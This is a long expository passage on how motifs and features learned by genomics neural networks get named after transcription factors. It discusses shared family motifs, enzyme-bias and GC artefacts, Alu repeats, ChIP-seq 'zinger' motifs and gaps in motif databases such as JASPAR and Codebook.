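Positive controls are worth running because they can fail. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, chose CTCF and another factor, MAX, as easy cases for five methods of scoring the letters in a sequence. For each sequence, they took the stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of it overlapped the recorded binding site. With one of the three models they tested, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 with every method. For MAX, which they also expected to be easy, it was only 0.2 to 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, which they chose as hard cases, most overlaps were close to zero. So although success on CTCF is good evidence that a method can work, it is rather poor evidence that the method has worked for another factor.

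Readers also need to be able to learn of the failures. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpreting machine-learning models in genomics. In 86% of them, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Most papers reported one to three successes and typically did not disclose whether the researchers had looked at other cases. Zhou and colleagues regard confirmation bias as inevitable when biologists judge selected examples by eye. Even if a method succeeds in only one case out of five, a researcher who looks at ten cases has an 89% chance of finding at least one success to report.

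A second defence is that prior knowledge ought to influence a name. An analyst who knows which factor the experiment targeted has good reason to expect its motif, and would lose information by treating all names alike. In an invented set of 1,000 patterns, suppose 500 contain a motif of an expected factor, 50 contain a motif of an unexpected factor, and 450 contain no whole motif. If matches occur at the rates in Koo and Eddy's experiment, about 490 patterns correctly receive an expected name and only one or two receive one wrongly. Unexpected names are correct for 49 patterns and wrong for about 97. The analyst is therefore right to trust the expected names more and to ask for further evidence before accepting the others, but should not discard the others, because they include every discovery in the set.

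I think this defence succeeds, but it depends on two conditions.

This defence holds as long as the list of expected factors is short and the analyst fixes it before the search. If the analyst adds every plausible partner after its match turns up, the list grows towards the whole database and the ratio falls from 300 towards 4.5. The defence also assumes that meaningless patterns are no more likely to match the expected names than other names. If a flaw in an experiment produces patterns that match an expected motif half the time, the ratio is about 2 and the match is almost no evidence, however small its P-value.

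An analyst can also use prior knowledge to choose among possible names, then present the chosen name as independent evidence that the network has learned the expected biology. Either step is legitimate alone, but doing both credits the network with something the analyst supplied. This happens most easily when several transcription factors share a motif.

### One motif, several transcription factors

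Related transcription factors often bind nearly the same sequences, so even a perfect copy of a real motif may fit several names. Medina and Benton (2026), in *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes*, measured this effect on ChIP-seq data for five factors in human liver. They extracted motifs with an evolutionary algorithm, not a neural network, but named them in the usual way, by running Tomtom against the 1,595 motifs in the HOCOMOCO database. They ran three versions of the algorithm 30 times each and kept up to ten distinct motifs per run. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one motif significantly matched the targeted factor, and the share in which the targeted factor was the top match for at least one motif. Ranges cover the three versions.

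| Targeted factor | Among the matches | Top match |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 100% | 100% |
| HNF4A | 100% | 0–3% |
| RXRA | 100% | 0–13% |
| YY1 | 87–97% | 0–13% |
| JUND | 47–80% | 0–7% |

The same problem occurred with MEME, a long-established motif-discovery program. It found a motif that matched the target in all five datasets, but the target was the top match only for CTCF. HNF4A ranked below its close relative HNF4G, and JUND ranked below other members of its family. MEME's motif for RXRA had 32 significant matches, with RXRA in fourth place. One of the evolved motifs for YY1 had 64, with YY1 in 41st place, so the target's presence among the matches can mean very little.

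The top name can also depend on the length of the pattern. When Medina and Benton restricted their algorithm to motifs of 6 to 10 letters, HNF4A came first in about a third of runs, but it almost never did with longer motifs. A setting that trims the edges of a pattern could change the name it gets.

Ambiguity on this scale is normal across the genome. *Global reference mapping of human transcription factor footprints* covers about 4.46 million footprints, short stretches of DNA where a bound protein has left a trace in the experimental data. After the researchers had merged closely related factors into shared archetypes, 80.7% of the footprints fitted at least one factor, but only 19.3% fitted a single factor unambiguously.

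Analysts often settle such cases by asking which member of the family is active in the cells under study. Sometimes this is clearly right. CTCF's close relative CTCFL has an almost identical motif but is active mainly in germ cells, so it is a poor explanation for a binding site in liver. But choosing this way adds the analyst's expectations to those already built into the database. If five relatives fit a pattern equally well, an analyst who thought one of them 70% likely before the search should still think it 70% likely afterwards. The same pattern could get one name in a liver study and another in a blood study, and each name would make it look as if the network had learned something specific to that tissue.

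Restricting the eligible names has a similar effect. Tseng and colleagues matched patterns from real experiments to the closest relevant human motif. They also counted how often the best match in the whole search was a relevant one. For the factor FOXA2, this was true of four motifs from their own network and two from a standard one. They call this requirement extremely strict, and the results for HNF4A and YY1 support that description. But a search limited to relevant motifs cannot return an irrelevant name, so getting a relevant one is not evidence for the network. Medina and Benton recommend reporting every significant match and the rank of each candidate, which lets readers see how much the choice within a family depended on knowledge of the cell type.

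### Conclusions built on names

Filter names matter more when researchers use them to infer which transcription factors work together. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) tested SATORI, which does this with an attention layer, the part of a network that weighs how strongly each position in a sequence relates to every other. SATORI finds pairs of filters with unusually high attention between them, names each filter after its top Tomtom match, and treats the link between the filters as an interaction between the two transcription factors.

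A reported interaction is correct only if both motif names are correct. In Koo and Eddy's networks with a window of 4, 28% of matches were relevant. At that rate, both names would be relevant in about 8% of pairs if errors were independent. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* also found that reading attention from individual sequences was noisy and led to many false positives. In one of Jabeen and Ben-Hur's simulations, with 60 planted interactions, a basic version of SATORI scored 0.33 on a measure that combines the share of reported interactions that are real with the share of real ones found. Adding a recurrent layer raised the network's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.96 but raised this score only to 0.36.

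SATORI's analysis tends to leave out filters without a match, so interactions that involve unrecorded motifs are likely to go unreported. To avoid matching errors, Jabeen and Ben-Hur also tried loading known motifs into the first layer before training. In simulations, this improved the inferred interactions but made the predictions less accurate. On human promoters, the stretches of DNA where genes begin, it greatly increased the number of interactions found, and more of them agreed with a database of known protein interactions. However, the simulations used planted JASPAR motifs, which favours filters made from JASPAR motifs. Every first-layer filter in such a network has a known name before training starts, so a match rate of 100% would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

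## Artefacts that receive a transcription factor's name

Koo and Eddy's artificial sequences contained only planted motifs and random letters. Data from real experiments also contain artefacts, which are patterns that the measurement produced. A network learns any pattern that improves its predictions, including artefacts, and a motif search can then give an artefact the name of a transcription factor.

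### Enzymes that prefer certain sequences

Two common experiments measure which stretches of DNA are open. DNase-seq cuts the DNA with the enzyme DNase I, while ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5 transposase, which also attaches short tags. Both enzymes reach open DNA more easily than packed DNA, so researchers sequence the fragments and count how many end at each position. These counts reflect both how open the DNA is and the enzymes' tendency to cut some open positions more often than others.

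*Comprehensive understanding of Tn5 insertion preference improves transcription regulatory element identification* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Tn5 inserted unevenly even into naked DNA, which has no proteins on it and is therefore open everywhere. Both the sequence and the physical shape of the DNA affected where the insertions fell. Earlier researchers had seen Tn5 produce "pseudo-TF footprints" on naked DNA, which are dips in the insertion counts like those left by a bound protein.

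Suppose Tn5 inserts three times as often at one short sequence as at other open positions. A network trained to predict where fragments end can reduce its error by learning that sequence. TF-MoDISco may then extract it from thousands of seqlets, and the resulting table of letter frequencies will look like any other motif.

Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, found such patterns in networks trained on data from the human cell line K562. For each stretch of 1,000 letters, a network predicted the total number of fragment ends (the counts) and their distribution along the stretch (the profile). The researchers ran TF-MoDISco separately on the attribution scores for each prediction. With ATAC-seq data, the count scores gave motifs of factors known to be important in these cells. Several patterns from the profile scores matched no known factor, and the most prominent of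 these resembled Tn5's preferred sequence. With DNase-seq data, only one pattern resembled DNase I's preference, and it was less common.

### Modelling the bias separately

Pampari and colleagues designed ChromBPNet, a two-part network, in response. They first train a small bias model on background regions with few fragment ends. Transcription factors should rarely be bound there, so the model mainly learns the enzyme's preference. They then freeze the bias model, scale its predictions to fit the full data, and train a larger network on whatever it leaves unexplained. After training, they disconnect the bias model and interpret only the larger network.

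In the cell line GM12878, Tn5 patterns dominated the profile scores before this correction and disappeared after it. GATA1 motifs provide stronger evidence as a negative control, because GM12878 cells do not produce GATA transcription factors and should show no footprint at these motifs. The uncorrected network predicted a footprint identical to the one the bias model predicted by itself, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for evidence of GATA1 binding. The corrected network predicted no footprint.

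The correction also made the two experiments agree better. The distance between the ATAC-seq and DNase-seq profiles of K562 was 0.81 in the raw data, 0.58 in the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 in the corrected ones. The first drop comes from smoothing out noise, and the second suggests that the correction removed something specific to each enzyme. Overcorrection could also make the profiles more alike by flattening them, but at one site bound by CTCF, the factor's footprint became visible only after the correction.

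This correction depends on the bias model having learned only bias. If some background regions contain bound transcription factors, the bias model may learn their motifs, and the correction will then remove these real motifs from the larger network. Users therefore check which patterns the bias model has learned before relying on it.

### A quality report that includes artefact entries

Stanford's *Bias model training and quality check report* shows this check for one bias model, listing the three closest Tomtom matches for each of the model's TF-MoDISco patterns. Besides transcription-factor motifs, the reference database contains enzyme-bias patterns, such as TN5_6 and DNASE_5, that the developers had "repeatedly seen in our datasets". According to the instructions, matches to enzyme patterns should have low q-values, while matches to transcription factors should have q-values above 0.0001,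 a sign that the transcription factor's name is wrong for the pattern.

These are five of the 35 patterns from the count scores, with q-values in brackets. The last column shows which name would come first if the database had no artefact entries.

| Seqlets | Best match | Second match | Third match | First name without artefact entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | DNASE_5 (6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | RXRA (0.0010) | RARA (0.0014) | RXRA |
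| 605 | TN5_6 (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷) | PAX5 (0.043) | ZNF121 (0.45) | PAX5 |
| 65 | ZNF121 (6.6 × 10⁻⁶) | PAX5 (0.00023) | TN5_6 (0.0011) | ZNF121 |
| 884 | ZNF384 (1.0) | none | none | ZNF384 |
| 218 | VDR (1.0) | ZNF134 (1.0) | ZNF524 (1.0) | VDR |

Without the artefact entries, the first two patterns would be named after RXRA and PAX5, both well-known transcription factors. Their q-values would also change, because a match's q-value can double when it moves from second place to first. RXRA's would rise to at most about 0.002, and PAX5's to about 0.09, though these figures are approximate because removing entries also changes the P-values. Both matches would still pass Tomtom's default threshold of 0.5, but neither would pass the report's cutoff of 0.0001. With a cutoff of 0.05, PAX5 would pass only if the database still contained the artefact entry that fits the pattern far better.

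The third pattern shows that artefact entries don't catch every artefact. Its top match is ZNF121, with a q-value well below the cutoff, and TN5_6 is third. The same three names appear in reverse order for the pattern with 605 seqlets, so they probably have similar motifs, and the two patterns may have a common source. An analyst who read only the top match would label one pattern an artefact and the other a transcription factor's motif.

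The last two patterns have q-values of 1.0, so their names are just the nearest database entries and fit no better than chance. Of the 35 patterns, 28 have a transcription factor as their best match. Five of those 28 matches have a q-value of 1.0, while fifteen pass a threshold of 0.5, ten pass 0.05 and four pass 0.0001.

The four include CTCF, with a q-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and SPIB, whose pattern is the second most common in the table, with 2,928 seqlets. These names are probably right, at least for the family of factors, so the bias model has probably learned transcription-factor motifs that it should not have. The instructions are to discard a bias model that has learned an obvious transcription-factor motif and train a new one with a stricter limit on the background regions.

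An artefact entry's name can also be wrong. Of the 15 patterns from the same model's profile scores, 11 best match a TN5 entry and none best matches a DNASE entry. The experiment therefore almost certainly used Tn5, and DNase I cannot have produced the pattern that matched DNASE_5. The match shows that the developers had seen a similar pattern before and regarded it as an artefact, but it doesn't establish where the pattern came from.

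For *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, researchers trained one bias model on a group of heart cells and confirmed that it had learned Tn5 motifs but no transcription-factor motifs. They then used it to correct for bias when training 1,015 networks covering 203 cell types. If they had overlooked a transcription-factor motif in the bias model, the correction could have weakened that motif in all 1,015 networks.

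### Sequences rich in G and C

The overall composition of DNA can also produce patterns that look like motifs. Suppose that G and C make up 60% of the letters in open regions and 40% in the background. Any particular string of eight Gs and Cs is then (0.3/0.2)⁸, or about 26, times as common in open regions, even if no protein binds it. A network can use such strings to distinguish open regions from the background. The strings can match many G-rich motifs in motif databases, including those of MAZ, KLF15 and PATZ1, which all appear as matches in the Stanford report.

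Researchers can prevent this by choosing background regions with the same share of G and C as the open ones, as Pampari and colleagues did. But a poor bias correction can bring the problem back. When they trained a bias model on naked DNA, it learned a stronger preference for A and T at certain positions than a model trained on background regions from cells. After they used the naked-DNA model to correct the GM12878 data, the larger network's patterns showed a strong G/C bias, presumably because the network had learned G and C to compensate for the bias model's excess of A and T. A bias model trained on background regions from another cell line, HepG2, did not cause this problem.

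The quality reports include a warning sign for it. If the correlation between the bias model's predicted counts and the measured counts in open regions is below −0.3, users should check whether more than three of the final network's top ten patterns are rich in G and C. The software stops the training if the correlation is below −0.5. A second report from Stanford gives a correlation of −0.45, so any factor names assigned to G-rich patterns from a network trained with that bias model would need extra evidence. Deleting all such patterns would be a mistake, though, because SP1 and several other important factors bind G-rich DNA.

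### Repeated DNA and the ZNF460 motif

The second Stanford report also contains a pattern with q-values that pass the 0.0001 cutoff for three different proteins, ZNF502, SMARCA5 and ZNF394. This may be because experiments on all three proteins picked up the same repeated sequence, which then entered the database under three names. The q-values cannot show whether this happened.

Repeats make up a large part of the human genome. One of them, the Alu element, is about 300 letters long and accounts for 11% of the genome. In *Alu-directed transcriptional regulation of some novel miRNAs*, Gu, Yi and colleagues (2009) extracted about 1.18 million Alu sequences from the genome's annotation. The training data of a model that learns from the genome therefore contains each part of the Alu element a great many times.

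HyenaDNA is such a model, a language model trained on the letters of the human reference genome. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on its third-layer activity and obtained 8,192 features. To name the features, they marked every letter of chromosome 14 that lies in a binding site listed by JASPAR. They measured each feature's precision (the share of letters activating it that lie in these sites) and recall (the share of letters in these sites that activate it). One feature responded to the letter C. Others coincided with particular motifs, and they highlighted three of these, including MA1596.1. They concluded from the relatively high precision that even a small model captures the binding preferences of transcription factors.

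MA1596.1 is the identifier of the motif for ZNF460, a zinc-finger protein. The letter counts in JASPAR's *Detailed information of matrix profile MA1596.1* give GCCTCAGCCTCCCGAG as the most frequent letters. This is how the other strand compares with Alu sequences from Gu and colleagues and from Batzer Lab's *Alu Alignments*:

| Source | Sequence | Letters shared with the motif |
|---|---|---|
| ZNF460 motif, other strand | CTCGGGAGGCTGAGGC | 16 of 16 |
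| Sequence listed under an AluSx element, Gu and colleagues | CTCGGGAGGCTGAGGC | 16 of 16 |
| Ya5a2 element, Batzer Lab | CTTGGGAGGCTGAGGC | 15 of 16 |
| Earlier stretch of the same Ya5a2 element | TTTGGGAGGCCGAGGC | 13 of 16 |

The motif thus coincides with part of the Alu element. An exact copy of these 16 letters would occur only once or twice in random DNA the size of the human genome, counting both strands. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found the ten letters GAGGCTGAGG, which lie inside the motif, in almost all Alu sequences. The Ya5a2 element has a T where the motif most often has a C, but this fits the motif's variation, since 32% of the sites behind the JASPAR motif also have a T there.

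A feature that responds to this part of the Alu element would therefore coincide with many of the listed ZNF460 sites, so high precision cannot show whether a feature detects ZNF460 binding or the Alu element. The Alu explanation is at least as plausible, because HyenaDNA learned from DNA sequence alone, and recognising a position within a common repeat helps a language model predict the letters that follow. Testing the feature on copies of the motif outside Alu elements, and on Alu elements in which mutations have destroyed the motif, would help to decide between the names. Guan and colleagues report no such test, and they do not mention repeats or masking (hiding repeats from an analysis).

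Masking repetitive regions is a common precaution. For example, Agrawal, Sambare and colleagues (2017) excluded them in *THiCweed* before clustering ChIP-seq sequences. But masking can also hide real binding sites. *Genetic features and genomic targets of human KRAB-zinc finger proteins* describes a large group of transcription factors, many of which recognise sequences inside transposable elements, the class of repeats that includes Alu. The ZNF460 motif comes from a ChIP-seq experiment, and an earlier JASPAR entry describes it as "Somewhat supported by SELEX", a method that finds a protein's preferred sequences in a test tube. So ZNF460 may really bind Alu elements. The database entry would then be correct, but a match to it would still not show that HyenaDNA had learned anything about ZNF460.

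### Correct names that mislead

A similar problem occurs in ChIP-seq experiments when a pattern is named correctly but the conclusion about the experiment's target is wrong. In *Non-targeted transcription factors motifs are a systemic component of ChIP-seq datasets*, Worsley Hunt and Wasserman (2014) searched 285 human datasets, covering 101 transcription factors, for 165 known motifs. Motifs like those of CTCF, JUN and the ETS family often appeared near the centres of peaks, the regions the experiment recovers, even when the experiment targeted a different factor. The paper calls these motifs, along with those like THAP11's, "zingers".

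Worsley Hunt and Wasserman shuffled the columns of the CTCF, JUN and GABPA motifs (GABPA is a member of the ETS family) and found the shuffled versions enriched in far fewer datasets, so the chance occurrence of short strings does not by itself explain the zingers. The original motifs also remained enriched after the researchers masked the targeted factor's own motif.

On average, 55% of the peaks in a dataset contained the target's motif. With two outliers excluded, an average of 12% of peaks had a zinger motif but not the target's, and the highest share in any dataset was 45%. In a dataset of 20,000 peaks, 12% is 2,400, which is easily enough for a network to learn the motif and for TF-MoDISco to extract it. In an experiment on the factor STAT1 in GM12878 cells, more than 30% of peaks had a zinger motif near the centre, while STAT1's own motif was no more common than in the background.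 A network trained on these data could predict the peaks fairly well without learning STAT1's motif.

Worsley Hunt and Wasserman tested whether the zinger factors really bind these places by comparing zinger peaks that had a strong motif with ChIP-seq data for the zinger factors themselves in the same cell type. On average, 75% of the CTCF zinger peaks overlapped a CTCF peak, compared with 38% for JUN and 28% for GABPA. All three figures were significantly higher than those for copies of the same motifs farther from the centre of a peak. The name is therefore usually right for CTCF. Some of the remaining JUN and GABPA sites may also be real, because related factors share these motifs and the comparison did not count sites bound only by a relative.

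It is much less clear that the targeted factor also binds there or works with the zinger factor. Zinger peaks had lower scores than peaks with the target's motif, and zinger motifs were also enriched in control experiments. Of 257,631 regions with a zinger motif but no target motif, 36% appeared in experiments on at least two different factors, and some appeared in experiments on as many as 41. If a region appears regardless of which protein an experiment targets, finding it in another experiment is weak evidence about that experiment's target.

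Of the regions that came up for several factors, 77% lay within 500 letters of a site occupied by cohesin, a ring-shaped protein complex that helps hold DNA in loops, compared with 13% of regions with the target's own motif. Worsley Hunt and Wasserman therefore suggest that zinger regions are "loading stations" where many proteins gather. The target might bind the DNA there directly, attach to another protein or visit only briefly. Or the antibody used to pull out the target might stick to some of the other proteins, and the region would then provide no evidence about the target. Agrawal and colleagues also found patterns that recur across ChIP-seq datasets and suggest that these may be connected with DNA loops.

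The overlap figures don't show which of these explanations is correct. A network trained on such data may correctly learn CTCF's motif, and a SATORI-style analysis may then link that motif to the target's. Before treating the link as a partnership between CTCF and the target, an analyst can compare the peaks that lack the target's motif with the list of recurring regions that Worsley Hunt and Wasserman published. If most of those peaks are on the list, the CTCF pattern probably comes more from how ChIP-seq works than from anything particular to the target.

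## Patterns that match nothing

A motif search can leave a real motif unnamed, as well as give an artefact the name of a transcription factor. A learned pattern with no match has four possible explanations. The database may lack the motif. The pattern may be a fragment of a known motif or a blend of several. It may be an artefact of the experiment or the analysis. Or it may be noise, which would not reappear if researchers retrained the network on a fresh sample of the data.

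The search result looks the same in all four cases, but researchers often drop unmatched patterns or call them new motifs without testing them. Either choice saves work, because saying anything about an unnamed pattern usually takes a new experiment, whereas an analyst can connect a named one to decades of literature on its transcription factor.

Many filters in early networks matched no motif in the database, but the database was only part of the reason. In Koo and Ploenzke's Basset networks, changing only the activation function cut the share of unmatched filters from 63% to 38%, so many of the unmatched filters had probably held only fragments of motifs.

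A blend can be a mistake, such as two patterns that a clustering program has averaged together, or it can be real. *Expanding the DNA Motif Lexicon of the Transcriptional Regulatory Code*, a preprint, describes composite elements, in which simple motifs sit next to each other in a fixed arrangement. Binding experiments in cells and in the test tube support its catalogue of these elements. A search for a composite element may return the name of one half, or nothing if neither half fits well enough.

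### How much the databases lacked

The Codebook project provides the best measure of the gaps in motif databases. A 2018 survey found that more than a quarter of the estimated 1,600 human transcription factors had no established motif. *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* (Jolma, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,804 experiments on 332 of these poorly characterised proteins and 61 better-known controls.

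The researchers used five kinds of experiment. ChIP-seq works in living cells, and the other four work outside them. HT-SELEX and SMiLE-seq select the pieces of random DNA that a protein binds, protein binding microarrays measure binding to DNA probes on a chip, and GHT-SELEX uses fragments of naked human DNA. The researchers could not check whether an experiment recovered the right motif, because nobody knew the right motifs. Their main rule was that at least two kinds of experiment had to give similar motifs for the same protein, and that these motifs had to predict the results of the other kinds.

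By this standard, 177 of the 332 proteins had a motif, as did 58 of the 61 controls. No single kind of experiment succeeded for more than 144 of the 177. The high success rate for the controls suggests the project missed few motifs. But similar experiments had already worked for most controls, so the miss rate for unfamiliar proteins could be higher.

Agreement between experiments is good evidence because their faults differ. In HT-SELEX, for example, the pattern ACGACG often appeared because it matches the fixed stretch of DNA that flanks every random sequence. ChIP-seq has no such stretch, so it would not reproduce the error. Agreement is weaker evidence when two experiments share materials. Several experiments used extracts from the same human cell line, and motifs of proteins abundant in those cells, including YY1 and the ETS family, sometimes appeared whichever protein was under study.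 The researchers therefore listed recurrent artefacts and removed motifs that closely resembled them, except for ETS-like motifs in controls from the ETS family. This is sensible, but a poorly known protein that really binds an ETS-like sequence could have lost its motif.

Expectation also played a part in the approval of experiments. In *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues, 2025), motifs had to score well in tests and also either agree across platforms or resemble the motifs of related proteins. A motif typical of its protein's family thus had an extra way to qualify. At least three annotators examined each experiment, and they could see how similar its motifs were to published ones. This probably made it somewhat easier for familiar motifs to pass, but most of the approved motifs were still unlike any known before.

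The 177 proteins had 129 distinct motifs. Jolma and colleagues grouped these with the motifs of 1,211 previously characterised human factors into 613 clusters, 92 of which (15%) contained only Codebook proteins. A different database and clustering method gave 135 such clusters out of 653 (21%). The paper's summary figure of around 130 new motifs is close to the higher count.

These shares give a rough idea of how many unmatched patterns the gaps could explain. If a network learned whole human motifs and every kind equally often, 15% to 21% of its patterns would have had no correct match among all the motifs known before Codebook. That is a substantial share, but much less than the 63% of Basset filters without a match. A single database has larger gaps. Jolma and colleagues count 1,421 human factors with a known motif, while the main JASPAR collection has 1,019 profiles for all vertebrates,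 too few for each of those factors to have its own.

The missing motifs have many binding sites. Jolma and colleagues looked for sites that contain a protein's motif, are conserved across mammals, and bind the protein both in cells and on naked DNA. They found 82,760 such sites for 101 Codebook proteins and 30,817 for 36 controls, or about 820 and 860 per protein. Nearly half of the clusters these sites form overlap CpG islands, stretches of DNA with many CG pairs, and many of the proteins that bind there recognise elaborate CG-rich motifs. An unmatched pattern rich in G and C may therefore be one of these motifs rather than an effect of the DNA's overall composition.

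Jolma and colleagues list 175 proteins that still have no known motif, and they doubt that 83 of these are transcription factors. A factor with a database entry can also produce a pattern that doesn't match the entry. In *GHT-SELEX demonstrates unexpectedly high intrinsic sequence specificity and complex DNA binding*, Jolma, Hernandez-Corchado and colleagues (2026) studied C2H2 zinc-finger proteins, the largest class of human transcription factors. These proteins bind DNA with a row of small domains, typically 11, and the researchers found that they usually use different parts of the row at different sites. One protein can therefore have several distinct motifs. JASPAR, however, aims for a single good profile per factor and adds variants only in exceptional cases, such as CTCF.

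### Patterns that look weak

For dozens of the Codebook proteins, the motif that predicted binding most accurately had few or no positions that required a particular letter. Analysts are often tempted to discard such "flat" motifs, which accept several letters at most positions, because they carry little information and look like poor evidence.

Jolma and colleagues tested whether these motifs were blurred versions of sharper ones. They rescaled the letter shares until the motif averaged 1 bit per position, and this nearly always made its predictions worse. For example, a position with 60% A and about 13% of each other letter carries 0.4 bits. Sharpened to 1 bit, it would have about 81% A and 6% of each other letter. This implies that A is about 13 times as common as any other letter in real binding sites, rather than 4.5 times. If the original shares were right, the sharpened motif gives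 many real sites too low a score.

Vorontsov and colleagues likewise found that a motif's information content hardly predicted its performance. Performance depended more on the type of experiment and the program that extracted the motif. They suggest that a flat motif may average several ways of binding. In line with this, combining two to four motifs for the same protein often predicted its binding sites much better than the best single motif.

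The order in which a program lists its motifs is a better but fallible guide. When Vorontsov and colleagues compared the first three motifs from each run, the first performed best about 75% of the time. In the remaining runs a lower-ranked motif did better, even though they had already removed common artefacts. The first motif may belong to a partner protein and match a database entry perfectly, while the unmatched pattern below it is the motif of the protein under study.

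Databases and analysts nevertheless favour informative motifs. JASPAR's documentation cites high information content as a mark of quality for profiles without outside support, and even the Codebook curators wanted "sufficient" information in the motif they chose to represent each protein. Flat motifs are also harder to name with Tomtom, because their columns resemble many others in the database.

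Low information is different from low complexity, which means that a pattern consists mostly of one or two repeated letters. A run of eight As, for example, can carry the maximum of 16 bits. *SPI1 benchmark reproducibility* compares TF-MoDISco with three older motif-discovery programs. The motifs that TF-MoDISco also recovered but JASPAR lacked tended to have low complexity. Such motifs are suspect because repeats and uneven DNA composition easily produce them. But the Codebook project also found five proteins that prefer simple sequences rich in A and T, so a pattern's appearance cannot settle whether it is real.

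### How the THAP11 motif got its name

The THAP11 motif, one of the zingers, was at first an unidentified pattern. Worsley Hunt and Wasserman pooled sequences from many ChIP-seq experiments after masking repeats and the motif of each experiment's own target. They drew five samples of 5,000 sequences and ran the program MEME on each. In all five samples, MEME found a CTCF motif and a second pattern. A database search with Tomtom found no match for the second pattern, even with the E-value threshold raised to 20, which is far too loose for a match to justify a name.

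The pattern appeared in all five samples, so it was unlikely to be noise. It could still have been an artefact, because the samples came from the same pool of experiments. The name came from separate work by Ngondo-Mbongo and colleagues, who had found that THAP11 binds a matching motif.

Researchers comparing mammalian genomes had already discovered a conserved element called M4, which later studies connected with THAP11. Trung, Kremmer and Mittler (2016), in *Biochemical and cellular characterization of transcription factors*, give its sequence as ACTAYRNNNCCCR, where Y stands for C or T, R for A or G, and N for any letter. It occurs 520 times in human promoters, and 317 of these occurrences are conserved in mice, rats and dogs, which a flaw in ChIP-seq could not explain.

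Trung and colleagues then asked which proteins bind M4 in lymphoid cells. They attached DNA with an intact or a mutated M4 to columns, passed cell extracts over them, and measured how much of each protein stuck. Of the 314 proteins they could quantify, seven bound the intact version at least twice as much as the mutated one. THAP11 bound it 11 times as much, and three proteins of the Ikaros family, which are specific to lymphocytes, bound it more than 100 times as much.

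Further mutations showed that M4 consists of two binding sites. Mutating the ACTAYR half stopped THAP11 from binding but not Ikaros, and mutating the CCCR half stopped Ikaros but not THAP11. Discarding M4 because it was missing from the database would have lost a real element, and labeling it only as THAP11 would have missed Ikaros, which also binds it in these cells.

### JASPAR 2026 and circular matches

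New releases fill some of the gaps, but the rules for adding a motif determine what later searches can find. JASPAR's curators add a motif to the core collection only if a separate publication supports it, for example by reporting a test-tube experiment that gives a motif similar to one from ChIP-seq. For *JASPAR 2026*, they examined 11,565 candidate profiles, including 2,425 from Codebook, and the core collection grew to 2,633 profiles.

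JASPAR's curators put good-looking profiles without outside support into the unvalidated collection. Most of the 433 profiles added in 2026 describe pairs of transcription factors binding together, and the curators could confirm only a few of these because hardly anyone has studied such pairs with suitable experiments. They also reviewed 638 older unvalidated profiles and found support for 41. So "unvalidated" often means that nobody has checked. Most scientists who say they searched JASPAR mean the core collection, so they can report that a pattern matches nothing even when it closely resembles one of the 1,231 unvalidated profiles.

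The 2026 release also introduced a deep learning collection of 353 patterns from the JASPAR team's 1,259 BPNet networks, which predict the ChIP-seq signal at every letter of DNA. The team extracted patterns with TF-MoDISco and clustered those from networks for the same factor. They accepted a cluster as representing the factor's own motif only if test-tube experiments supported it.

The requirement for outside evidence guards against a common error. A network trained on ChIP-seq data for one factor can easily learn CTCF's motif, which the team might otherwise have listed under the wrong factor. Test-tube experiments with the factor itself have different faults from ChIP-seq, so agreement between the two is good evidence that the motif belongs to the factor.

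But the same requirement makes some later comparisons circular. The JASPAR team acknowledge that they validated the network-derived profiles by matching them with existing ones, and they take this as a reason to maintain collections of conventional profiles. The match rate of the 353 patterns is not evidence in favour of the networks either, because patterns without a counterpart were excluded. A motif that a factor binds only in cells, perhaps because the factor needs a partner, is likely to be missing for the same reason. The pages for individual networks do show the other patterns that TF-MoDISco found.

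Circularity can also arise when someone trains a new network on the same ChIP-seq data and matches its patterns to this collection. Both networks may have learned the same flaw, so the match adds almost nothing to the entry's existing support from test-tube experiments. Researchers who search the deep learning collection together with the core collection will also find many near-duplicates, which lower one another's q-values.

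The collection is therefore a sound source of names, but it is poorly suited to testing whether networks discover biology. Codebook also required agreement, but mainly between new experiments on the same protein. This kept the protection without the circularity, because a motif could qualify without resembling anything already in a database.

### Unannotated features in models of cells

The same problem arises with features that researchers extract using sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million single cells. These models take genes as input rather than DNA letters, so a feature responds to a set of genes.

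Kendiukhov annotated each feature by taking the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and testing whether they overlapped with known gene sets in five databases more than chance would predict. In Geneformer, 47.6% of the 82,525 features had no significant overlap, and the share ranged from 41% to 55% across layers. In scGPT, about 69% of the 24,527 features had none.

Kendiukhov ran two tests on a selection of Geneformer's layers to find out whether the unannotated features were noise. One test grouped them by shared genes, and only 2% to 3% fell into clusters of their own. In the other, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features shared a co-activation module (a group of features that tend to be active at the same time) with annotated features.

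Kendiukhov gives three reasons to be cautious about taking the second result as evidence that the unannotated features take part in known biology. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which cover 96% to 99.5% of all features, so sharing a module with an annotated feature is almost unavoidable. Features may also be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology. Finally, Kendiukhov did not test the unannotated features by perturbing genes. He concludes that most of them are not random noise, but that this does not make them biologically meaningful. The evidence that they are not noise is itself weak, because unannotated features belong to modules about as often as features in general do, and the test would have given nearly the same result whether or not they meant anything.

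The study's more demanding test worked only for annotated features. Kendiukhov switched off 50 richly annotated features one at a time and compared the effect on the genes in each feature's annotation with the effect on all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, which is some evidence that the annotations describe what the features do. Unannotated features have no such list of genes, although the 20 genes that activate each one most strongly might have served instead.

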